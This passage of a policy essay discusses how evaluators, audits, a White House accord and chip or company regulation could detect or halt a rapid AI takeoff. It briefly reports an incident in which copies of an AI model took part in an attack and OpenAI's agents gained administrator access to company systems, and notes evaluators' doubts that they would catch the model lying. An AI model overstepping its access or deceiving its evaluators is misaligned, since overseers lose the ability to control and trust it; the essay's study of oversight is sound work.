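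NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than the original promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve who joins the assessors' teams and choose which employees the assessors meet. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the magazine's criticism.

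In September, more than 100 researchers and others had set out stricter conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to control what they publish and have no other significant business with the company. They also want several organisations to work in each laboratory and to say publicly where they disagree. METR's position at Anthropic comes closer to these conditions than the arrangements at OpenAI do, though Anthropic still chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

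Even evaluators with good access need time. The Hugging Face investigators agreed their questions with OpenAI on 29 July and published on 26 August, four weeks later. They had so much material that they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it, using about $400,000 worth of computing. The model made errors that they sometimes missed for a long time. Other copies of it had taken part in the attack, and although Wijk and colleagues found no case in which it lied to them, they were not confident they would have noticed. In a takeoff of a few weeks, evaluators would have to trust such AI even more and would have less time to check it.

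#### Audits and the accord

An audit law, such as Illinois's SB 315, would give laboratories less freedom to decide whether to admit outsiders. Its usefulness during a takeoff depends on how often the auditors visit. If they came once a year, on a date unrelated to the laboratory's progress, the chance of a visit during an eight-week takeoff would be only 15 per cent. Visits every three months would raise the chance to about 62 per cent. Even then, the auditors would need time to understand what they saw, and a regulator would need time to act on it.

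Sarma and colleagues likewise think yearly assessments would be too slow if AI advanced very quickly, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more broadly that the world would have to respond much faster than human institutions are built to. A law could help by requiring laboratories to report continuously and letting a named official order an immediate halt, with any appeal heard afterwards.

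So far, American states have mostly acted after the damage was done. In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve documents. Although these powers could not stop a training run that had started the week before, they can uncover facts that a company would prefer to hide, and the prospect of facing them may make managers more careful.

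In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its November projects as a way of keeping this promise, and thezvi finds that plausible. If so, a company can satisfy the accord by giving outsiders far narrower access than METR has at Anthropic. The accord may make it embarrassing for a company to admit no outsiders, but it gives nobody the right to enter a laboratory without the company's consent or to stop its work.

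### Regulating chips or companies

Benthall ended his case against Bostrom by suggesting that regulators of computing hardware and data storage may have more influence on AI's future than algorithm designers. He thought hardware and data, rather than algorithms, would limit the growth of machine intelligence. His suggestion applies less well to a software intelligence explosion, which by definition needs no additional chips.

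A government that only restricted the sale of new chips would not affect the chips a laboratory already had. Rules that apply above a fixed amount of training compute would also become less effective as software improved. Suppose a rule covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If software became a thousand times as efficient, a developer could train an equally capable model with 10²³ FLOP and escape the rule. Even at the commonly cited rate of threefold a year, the compute needed would fall to a third of the limit after one year.

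It is not yet known whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. If they can, a fixed stock of chips would slow research only a little. Otherwise, it could slow research considerably.

Restricting data would probably have less effect, because models can get better at AI research by learning from their own attempts at problems. It would have more effect in fields such as biology.

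Rules for companies can cover what a laboratory does with the chips it has. A regulator could require the laboratory to report how much of its research AI performs, keep monitors running and stop when progress passes an agreed rate. The regulator could decide which companies to cover based on their spending on research and development, which firms already record carefully for tax purposes. This criterion would not become outdated each time algorithms improve. It would work best while only a few rich companies could start a software explosion, and less well once better software let smaller ones start one.

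If software alone drives the acceleration, rules for companies are more useful than hardware controls for noticing it. Control over existing hardware is the more reliable way to stop it, because every automated researcher has to run on a chip, and a firm that might move its profits abroad overnight could not move a data centre. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's own computing system. To be sure of stopping a takeoff, a regulator would therefore need a way to cut the power that did not depend on software the agents could reach.
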